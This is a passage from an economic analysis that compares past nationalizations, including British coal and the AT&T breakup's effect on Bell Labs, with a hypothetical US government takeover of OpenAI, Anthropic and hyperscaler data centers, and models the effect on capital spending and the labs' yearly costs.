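AT&T replaced the lost fee with its own income. Its long-distance business paid about half the cost of research, and the equipment and information businesses paid the rest. At a seminar recorded in *Research at Bell* (MIT Research Program on Communications Policy, 1984), Arno Penzias, who ran research at Bell Labs, said that no single part of AT&T had much control over the research. He also said that the pace had quickened and that AT&T would now sell or trade information it used to give away.

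At first, the breakup did little harm to Bell Labs' budget. The lab lost about 7,000 of its 25,000 employees, but they moved to other parts of the old telephone system. Noll (1987), in *Bell system R&D activities*, found that the breakup caused no major change in staffing or funding, although he worried about how stable the funding would be. The National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) cites later figures from Noll for Bell Labs and its offshoots combined. The number of researchers rose from 1,200 in 1981 to about 1,920 in 1997, then fell to 1,570 in 2001. Research and development spending rose from $3.2 billion in 1981 to $6 billion in 2001, but if those figures are not adjusted for inflation, rising prices account for the whole increase.

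The decline is much clearer in basic research, which aims at new knowledge rather than a particular product. In 1982, AT&T's president promised the Senate that the company would not skimp on basic research. Physics Today's *Bell Labs Research Regroups as Parent Lucent Shrinks* (2001) reports that Bell Labs had 300–400 people doing research in the physical sciences in the late 1970s and only about 60 in 2001.

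The end of the telephone fee cannot explain all of this decline. AT&T split itself up again in the mid-1990s, and most of Bell Labs went to a new equipment maker, Lucent. Lucent's business collapsed in 2001, the same year it began spinning off its chip business. IBM and Xerox cut back their laboratories in the same period without losing a fee like AT&T's. The breakup probably contributed to the decline, because it exposed AT&T to competition and made long-term research harder to justify, but its effect is hard to separate from everything that followed.

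*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) uses patents to estimate the breakup's effect on innovation. The Bell companies filed about 107 (24%) fewer patents a year than the paper estimates they would have filed without the breakup, but the number of their most important patents did not fall. Other companies more than made up the difference, and telecommunications patents by American inventors rose 19% compared with patents in similar technologies.

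Competitors gained partly because the local companies could now buy equipment from anyone. Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. Patents are a poor measure of basic research, which may lead to products only decades later, so these results are compatible with Bell Labs losing physicists. But they suggest that a weaker central laboratory need not mean less innovation across the industry.

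The seven regional firms also set up a shared laboratory, Bellcore, which about 3,000 people from Bell Labs joined. All seven helped fund its core projects, but each could refuse to pay for the rest. They soon began competing with one another in new businesses, and by 1995 they had decided to sell the laboratory. The Scientist's *Bellcore May Find New Life After Sale* reports that growing competition had made them less willing to share it. Anthropic's big backers are also rivals, but each gets rent from Anthropic in return for its backing.

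### Comparing the cases with AI

| Case | What the state or court took from the owner | What the owner kept | Who received compensation | Who paid for later investment or research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British coal, 1947 | Mines and related assets | The companies, their cash and some other businesses | The companies | The Coal Board, from coal sales and government loans |
| British steel, 1951 and 1967 | Whole companies, including engineering | Nothing in those companies | Shareholders | The state corporation, under a plan the government approved |
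| France, 1982 | Parent companies and control of their subsidiaries | Nothing in the parents | Shareholders | The state, banks it mostly owned and investors without votes |
| AT&T, 1984 | Local telephone companies | Long distance, equipment and Bell Labs | Nobody, though shareholders received shares in the new firms | AT&T's remaining businesses |

A labs-only takeover would be most like the nationalization of British coal in that the hyperscalers would remain private companies, with their other income and some compensation to spend. The coal case also suggests that the government should not expect them to put that money back into the business it had taken. Amazon, for example, would have no reason to invest its compensation in a state-owned Anthropic.

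The AT&T case is reassuring about how long a lab's funding can last after a split, but Bell Labs stayed with a parent that still had a very profitable long-distance business. A nationalized OpenAI or Anthropic would lose its private backers, and the government would have to replace them. Google DeepMind would keep its rich parent in a labs-only takeover, so it is in some ways a closer match for Bell Labs.

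The payments also go in a different direction. The telephone companies paid for Bell Labs' research, so ending the fee saved them money. The stand-alone AI labs buy from the companies that fund them, and Anthropic owes its three big cloud suppliers far more than they have agreed to invest in it. If Amazon stopped supplying a nationalized Anthropic, it would lose a large customer, so it has a reason to continue that the telephone companies never had. Amazon would also have more to lose if the government stopped paying.

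AI also takes up far more of its funders' income. The local companies' contribution to research and systems engineering in 1982 equaled about 0.7% of AT&T's total sales, and AT&T could get that much elsewhere. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's capital spending equaled 54% of its revenue. This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat because Bell Labs did not pay to build the telephone network. Still, no other Meta business could replace the advertising income.

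Bell Labs had years to adjust, and so did the coal industry, whose investment plan ran for 15 years. An AI lab would have much less time. If a takeover froze its computing power for a year while its rivals' quadrupled, in line with Anthropic's recent spending, a lab that started level with them would end the year with a quarter of their computing power.

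## Calculations: spending under three sizes of takeover

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta would probably go ahead with most of their planned construction if the US government nationalized only OpenAI and Anthropic. Under illustrative assumptions, 70% to 90% of it would continue. Taking over the four companies' data centers as well would cost the government far more, because it would then have to pay for the construction.

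The calculations below use $730 billion, the midpoint of the four companies' capex guidance for 2026, as one year of spending. The companies had spent most of the 2026 money by September, so a takeover would mainly affect 2027, when Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars. The percentages would be the same, but each 10% lost would be $100 billion instead of $73 billion.

### Who would control the money

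The table compares a labs-only takeover with two larger ones. All amounts are rough annual estimates, and the interest is based on the government paying market prices and borrowing at 4.5%.

| | Labs only | Labs plus AI and cloud units | Whole conglomerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls search and advertising cash | Alphabet and Meta | Alphabet and Meta, which no longer own data centers | The state |
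| Who decides on new data centers | The hyperscalers' managers | The state | The state |
| What the state must fund | The labs' losses, about $50 billion if their revenue stops growing | The labs' losses, plus about $260 billion for data centers ($400 billion with Meta's) | The labs' losses, plus about $30 billion for data centers |
| Interest on the purchase price | $90–135 billion | $45 billion for each trillion dollars paid | About $518 billion for the hyperscalers, plus the labs' $90–135 billion |

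In a labs-only takeover, the government would probably pay more in interest than it would to cover the labs' losses. Neither payment would give it a say in whether Google builds its next data center.

Taking the AI and cloud units would give the government that decision, but not the companies' other income, which now helps pay for the capex. AWS, Alphabet and Microsoft account for about $513 billion of the planned capex, assuming AWS keeps its third-quarter share of Amazon's total and counting all of Alphabet's and Microsoft's spending. At the third-quarter pace, AWS earns about $108 billion a year before interest and tax, and Google Cloud at most $78 billion. Microsoft does not report Azure's profit separately, but if Azure kept half its revenue after running costs, it would add $66 billion. The three units' income would then fall about $260 billion short of the capex. Including Meta's data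 centers, which have almost no outside customers, would add $140 billion of capex and widen the gap to about $400 billion.

If the private owners of Google search, Facebook and Instagram paid the state $100 billion a year to rent machines, the gap would shrink to about $300 billion.

If the government owned the whole conglomerates, their operating cash flow would cover all but about $30 billion of the planned capital spending. After paying interest on the purchase price of the hyperscalers alone, the government would be about $548 billion short.

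Even without the interest, the gap may grow. West (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, cites a Morgan Stanley projection that big tech companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and generate only half that in cash. The four companies' recent accounts look better, since their operating cash flow nearly matches their 2026 spending plans. But if the projection is right, a government that bought the conglomerates for their cash would also take over a building program that needs about $1.5 trillion from other sources.

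### A formula for the labs-only case

In a labs-only takeover, the hyperscalers could build less for two reasons. The labs might order less computing power, and owners might hold back because they fear being next. A simple formula combines the two:

R = (1 − f)(1 − s(1 − h)(1 − r))

- R is the share of planned spending that continues.
- s is the share of planned spending that depends on the labs' orders.
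- h is the share of those orders that the state honors.
- r is the share of the dropped capacity that the hyperscalers let to other customers.
- f is the share of the remaining spending that owners cut for fear of being next.

Suppose 40% of the $730 billion, or $292 billion, depends on the labs (s = 0.4). The state honors half of the orders (h = 0.5), so $146 billion is at risk. The hyperscalers find other customers for half of that capacity (r = 0.5), and fear causes no further cuts (f = 0). They cancel $73 billion of building and go ahead with $657 billion, which is 90% of the original total (R = 0.9).

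If the state honors none of the orders (h = 0), the whole $292 billion is at risk. If the hyperscalers can lease only a quarter of the capacity to others (r = 0.25), they keep $73 billion of that spending and cancel $219 billion. They still spend $511 billion, and R is 0.7.

Fear among owners can reduce spending by a similar amount on its own. If the state honors half the orders and other customers take half the rest, but owners also cut a tenth of what remains (f = 0.1), R falls from 0.9 to 0.81 and spending drops to about $591 billion.

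All of these inputs are illustrative. The evidence can narrow some of them, but it cannot settle any.

### How much spending depends on the labs

OpenAI and Anthropic account for just over 40% of the backlogs at Microsoft and AWS, which is the best argument for setting s at 0.4. That is probably too high for the four companies together now, because Meta builds mostly for itself and about a third of Amazon's capex is unrelated to AWS.

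Multiplying Microsoft's planned capex by the labs' share of backlog gives about $75 billion, and the same calculation for AWS gives $61 billion. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google equals roughly a quarter of Google's cloud backlog, which passed $500 billion in July. If half of Alphabet's capex serves cloud customers, which is a guess, about $24 billion of it depends on Anthropic. The three amounts total $160 billion, or 22% of the four companies' planned capex. If s is 0.22 and the state honors half the orders, $690 billion of spending would continue instead of $657 billion.

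The labs' share may rise, however. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects that OpenAI and Anthropic will use 31% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2027. The leading lab, which Dean assumes is OpenAI, will own 6% of the world total, so the two labs will rent the other 25%. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta will own 63%. If the labs rented only from those four, they would occupy 40% of the four companies' machines. They also rent from Oracle and smaller firms, so Dean's numbers put s below 0.4. Patel's more recent forecast, that the two labs will control most of the usable supply by 2028, would push s above 0.5. A range of 0.2 to 0.6 covers all of these estimates.

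### How many orders the state would honor

The value of h is mostly a political choice, because under the known terms a change of owner would not by itself end Anthropic's minimum commitments. A government that wanted the labs to keep advancing would have a strong reason to pay.

But the hyperscalers are also building for orders that the labs have not firmly placed, such as Anthropic's later purchases of computing power on Google's chips. A government that wanted to slow AI down could drop those purchases without breaking a contract. So h could be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the government's aims.

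### Whether other customers would take the space

Compute was scarce in 2026, which suggests r would be high. Anthropic was paying a premium for short-term access to machines, and Microsoft had more demand than it could meet. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, urged Congress and the administration to address a "strategic compute shortage".

But the labs cause much of this shortage. If the state cut both labs' orders, it would both free up their machines and remove two of the most eager bidders for them. Finding tenants for $50 billion of unwanted capacity might be easy, but finding them for $292 billion would be harder.

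If demand for AI fell more generally, r would be lower still. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali 2026) describes how the hyperscalers might respond if an investment bubble burst but the damage stayed mostly within the AI industry. They would borrow less and at higher rates, halt data center construction (especially at sites they don't own), and cut research. If the government took over the labs during such a slump, few private tenants would be available to rent the labs' space. Values of r between 0.25 and 0.75 seem reasonable when the rest of the market is healthy.

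### How much fear might cost

The four companies did not visibly cut their spending over the threats of 2026, but no takeover was close, so there is little evidence for estimating f. One benchmark is the companies' dependence on outside money.

If a seizure had frightened lenders and shareholders so badly that the hyperscalers could spend only the cash from their operations, Alphabet would have had to cut its third-quarter capex by 18% and Meta by 6%. Amazon would have had to cut about 20%, judging by its past twelve months, and Microsoft would not have had to cut at all. The same percentage cuts to the four companies' 2026 plans would total about $88 billion, or 12% of planned capex.

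So f = 0.1 is a serious shock, close to a complete loss of outside funding, though the companies could soften it by drawing on savings. f would go much higher only if managers left some of their own advertising and software cash unspent. They might do that if they expected the state to take the new data centers for less than the centers cost, or if capex kept growing faster than operating cash flow and left them needing more from investors. A range of 0 to 0.2 for f allows for some of this holding back.

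### Which input matters most

The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time while the others stay at s = 0.4, h = 0.5, r = 0.5 and f = 0. With all four at those values, $657 billion of spending continues.

| Input | Range tried | Spending that continues ($ billion) | Difference ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that depends on lab orders (s) | 0.2 to 0.6 | 694 to 621 | 73 |
| Share of orders the state honors (h) | 0 to 1 | 584 to 730 | 146 |
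| Share of dropped capacity let to others (r) | 0.25 to 0.75 | 621 to 694 | 73 |
| Owners' cut from fear (f) | 0 to 0.2 | 657 to 526 | 131 |

The state's decision about orders makes the largest difference, mainly because the government could honor all of them, none, or any share in between. For the same size of change, though, fear matters far more. Raising f by 0.1 removes about $66 billion of building, while raising s by 0.1 removes $18 billion and lowering h or r by 0.1 removes about $15 billion. Fear affects all the companies' projects, including the data centers Meta builds for its own apps, while the other inputs affect only what the hyperscalers build for the labs.

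If the state honors every order, s and r drop out of the formula, leaving R = 1 − f. A government can therefore protect the hyperscalers' construction from the loss of the labs' business by paying the labs' bills. Those payments wouldn't remove the fear of a further takeover, because the government would still have to convince Amazon's managers that it would leave AWS alone or pay full value for it.

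The inputs also affect one another, which the formula ignores. A government that dropped the labs' orders would look more dangerous to other owners, so f would probably rise as h fell. It would also put a lot of space on the market, so r would fall. If the state honored no orders, other customers took a quarter of the freed space, and owners cut the remaining spending by a fifth, spending would drop to $409 billion. If the labs' share were also raised to 0.6, it would drop to $321 billion, less than half of what the companies planned.

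The formula omits two things that could raise spending. The government might owe Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft up to $650 billion for their shares in the labs, and they could put some of that money into data centers. The government might also order more computing power than the labs had planned to buy, in which case the hyperscalers might build more than before.

### What the labs would cost each year

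Anthropic owed $69.8 billion on its orders in the 12 months after September 2026, according to Sean, and its November 10 amendment raised this to $70.7 billion. At the third-quarter pace, its revenue is $67.8 billion a year. If sales stopped growing, they would cover all but $2.9 billion of the commitments.

Anthropic also has to pay its staff and other bills from the same revenue. Its costs in the third quarter, excluding compute and the non-cash charge for employees' donations, were about $5.7 billion, or $22.7 billion a year. Some of that is probably share-based pay, which a state owner would likely have to replace with cash.

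The next table adds these costs to the compute bill and subtracts revenue. For the later years, it uses the average of about $117 billion a year that Anthropic has committed to pay from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Anthropic's yearly revenue | State pays, October 2026 to September 2027 | State pays per year, October 2027 to December 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles to 135.6 | Nothing (surplus of 42.3) | 4.2 |
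| Rises by half to 101.7 | Nothing (surplus of 8.4) | 38.1 |
| Stays at 67.8 | 25.5 | 72.0 |
| Falls by a quarter to 50.9 | 42.5 | 89.0 |
| Falls by half to 33.9 | 59.4 | 105.9 |

A private Anthropic would probably do better than in any of these rows, since its revenue grew 47% in the third quarter. The lower rows matter because a takeover could drive customers away without lowering the lab's bills. The later figures are also low in one respect, because they hold other costs level and include only signed contracts. A state lab that wanted to keep up with its rivals would need to buy more than that.

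Congress might not have to appropriate anything for several years, because the government would also get Anthropic's savings. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from its November listing, more than first reported, because the banks running the sale used their option to buy extra shares (Anthropic, 2026). It sold another $26.0 billion of shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom. Together with the cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September, the total is about $249 billion before fees and fourth-quarter spending.

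If revenue stayed at $67.8 billion a year, those savings would cover nearly the whole gap until the end of 2030, leaving Congress to provide only about $10 billion. If revenue were cut in half, the savings would last until the middle of 2029, after which the state would have to pay about $106 billion a year.

Investors counted these savings when they valued the company, so the government would have paid for them when it bought the lab. A state-owned Anthropic also could not expect suppliers to buy another $26 billion of its shares.

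OpenAI's yearly bills are harder to estimate because it has not published a payment schedule. If its $730.4 billion of contracts came due evenly over ten years, it would owe $73 billion a year against revenue of just under $50 billion. The state would have to add at least $23 billion a year, before paying any staff. Ramzanali cites a February report that OpenAI expected negative cash flow until 2030 and would burn $111 billion more through that year, which implies a similar need of about $22 billion a year.

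The first-year cost for both labs together would therefore be about $50 billion if revenue stopped growing and the government did not draw on the labs' savings. That is a quarter of the federal research portfolio that Schneier and Sanders cite. Congress could afford it, but the cost would rise just when the labs were losing customers and looked least worth supporting.

### An AI Manhattan Project

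Other writers who describe large government roles in AI make very different assumptions about who pays. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, a study for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) imagine a US government project that pools private companies' AI resources and spends the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. The Manhattan Project's peak of 0.4% of GDP would be about $122 billion a year today, and Apollo's 0.8% would be $244 billion.

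Berg and Ho then estimate what the larger budget could buy in three years. In their calculation, four-fifths of the money goes on hardware, and each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year. Running all the chips for 100 days at 40% of their top speed could train a model with about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. A second estimate, based on Nvidia's projected sales, gives about 3 × 10²⁹. They settle on roughly 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. They think the US could supply the power needed, about 7.4 gigawatts.

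The study assumes "ample investment and political support" and does not specify how much the project would rely on private companies. The four hyperscalers plan to spend three times as much in 2026 as the $244 billion a year that seemed enormous in July 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) put the biggest American technology companies' spending for the year at about $670 billion, or 2% of GDP, which is two and a half times the Apollo program's share of GDP.

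An Apollo-sized budget could therefore do little more than make up for a badly handled takeover. If the state dropped all the labs' orders and the hyperscalers rented only a quarter of the space to others, the hyperscalers would cancel $219 billion of building. The government would have to spend nearly all of its $244 billion to restore the original total. Pooling existing machines is more promising, though a government can pool the same machines only once. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring forward the growth of training runs by about a year.

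### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, follows a fictional lab called OpenBrain as it builds the world's largest data centers. Private customers and investors pay for most of the growth. In Dean's supplement to the scenario, the leading lab's revenue rises from $45 billion in 2026 to $140 billion in 2027, while its compute costs rise from $40 billion to $100 billion. Microsoft and Amazon build aggressively because OpenAI and Anthropic keep ordering more. The world spends $600 billion on AI data centers in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027.

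Events have so far outpaced parts of this forecast. Anthropic alone had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and at its third-quarter pace it will pass $45 billion for the year. It spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on compute, compared with the 89% that Dean's figures imply for the leading lab in 2026.

In the scenario's more hopeful ending, the United States combines its leading AI projects to give OpenBrain more resources. Like a takeover, this changes who uses the machines, but it mainly redistributes computing power that companies have already paid for. Dean's forecast assumes private building through 2027 and includes no case in which the owners respond to a takeover by spending less.

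In one place, the forecast treats an owner's reasons for spending as important. It has Meta's share of the world's AI compute falling from 12% to 9% because Meta's AI models don't earn enough to justify building as fast as its rivals. Meta's machines still increase sevenfold. By the same logic, a hyperscaler that lost its best AI customers would keep building, but more slowly than before.

### A lab under state pressure

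The thought experiment in jhallard's essay starts from the opposite end, with money that dries up. The government forces a lab to retrain its model, and a few senior researchers quit. Investors, who had valued the lab at 25 times its revenue, stop paying that much. The government then has to guarantee the lab's computing contracts, and in return it gets board seats and more classified work. Customers drift away because the lab has become slow, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

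In the formula, the government sets h at 1 by guaranteeing the contracts, but only after its threats have raised f. The state's bill then grows every year because the rent is fixed while the lab's sales are falling. This moves the state from the middle rows of the cost table to the bottom row.

Anthropic's finances have changed since the essay was written. At its listing price, it was still worth about 22 times its yearly revenue, so its shares could fall just as far. But it no longer has to raise money soon to pay its suppliers, and with $249 billion in hand, it could survive a long fight with the government before needing a guarantee. The essay's account fits OpenAI better, because OpenAI's contracts are large compared with its revenue.

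### Why the scenarios disagree

The three accounts reach different results largely because each starts from a different source of money. Berg and Ho assume that the government finds the budget, and look for physical limits such as power. Dean assumes that customers keep paying the labs and that the hyperscalers build to match. In jhallard's essay, private investors lose confidence and the treasury has to replace them. A labs-only takeover could combine all three, with public money going into the labs, private money still going into data centers, and lenders wondering which companies the government will take next.

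Berg and Ho's budget, Dean's forecast of compute ownership and jhallard's story of a failing lab do not estimate how Alphabet or Meta would use their advertising cash after the state had taken OpenAI and Anthropic. Alphabet might build faster, because it would still own a private frontier lab and its main rivals would answer to Congress. Or it might conclude that the government nationalizes successful labs, and buy back its own shares instead. All three sources are compatible with either choice, so none of them supplies a value for f.
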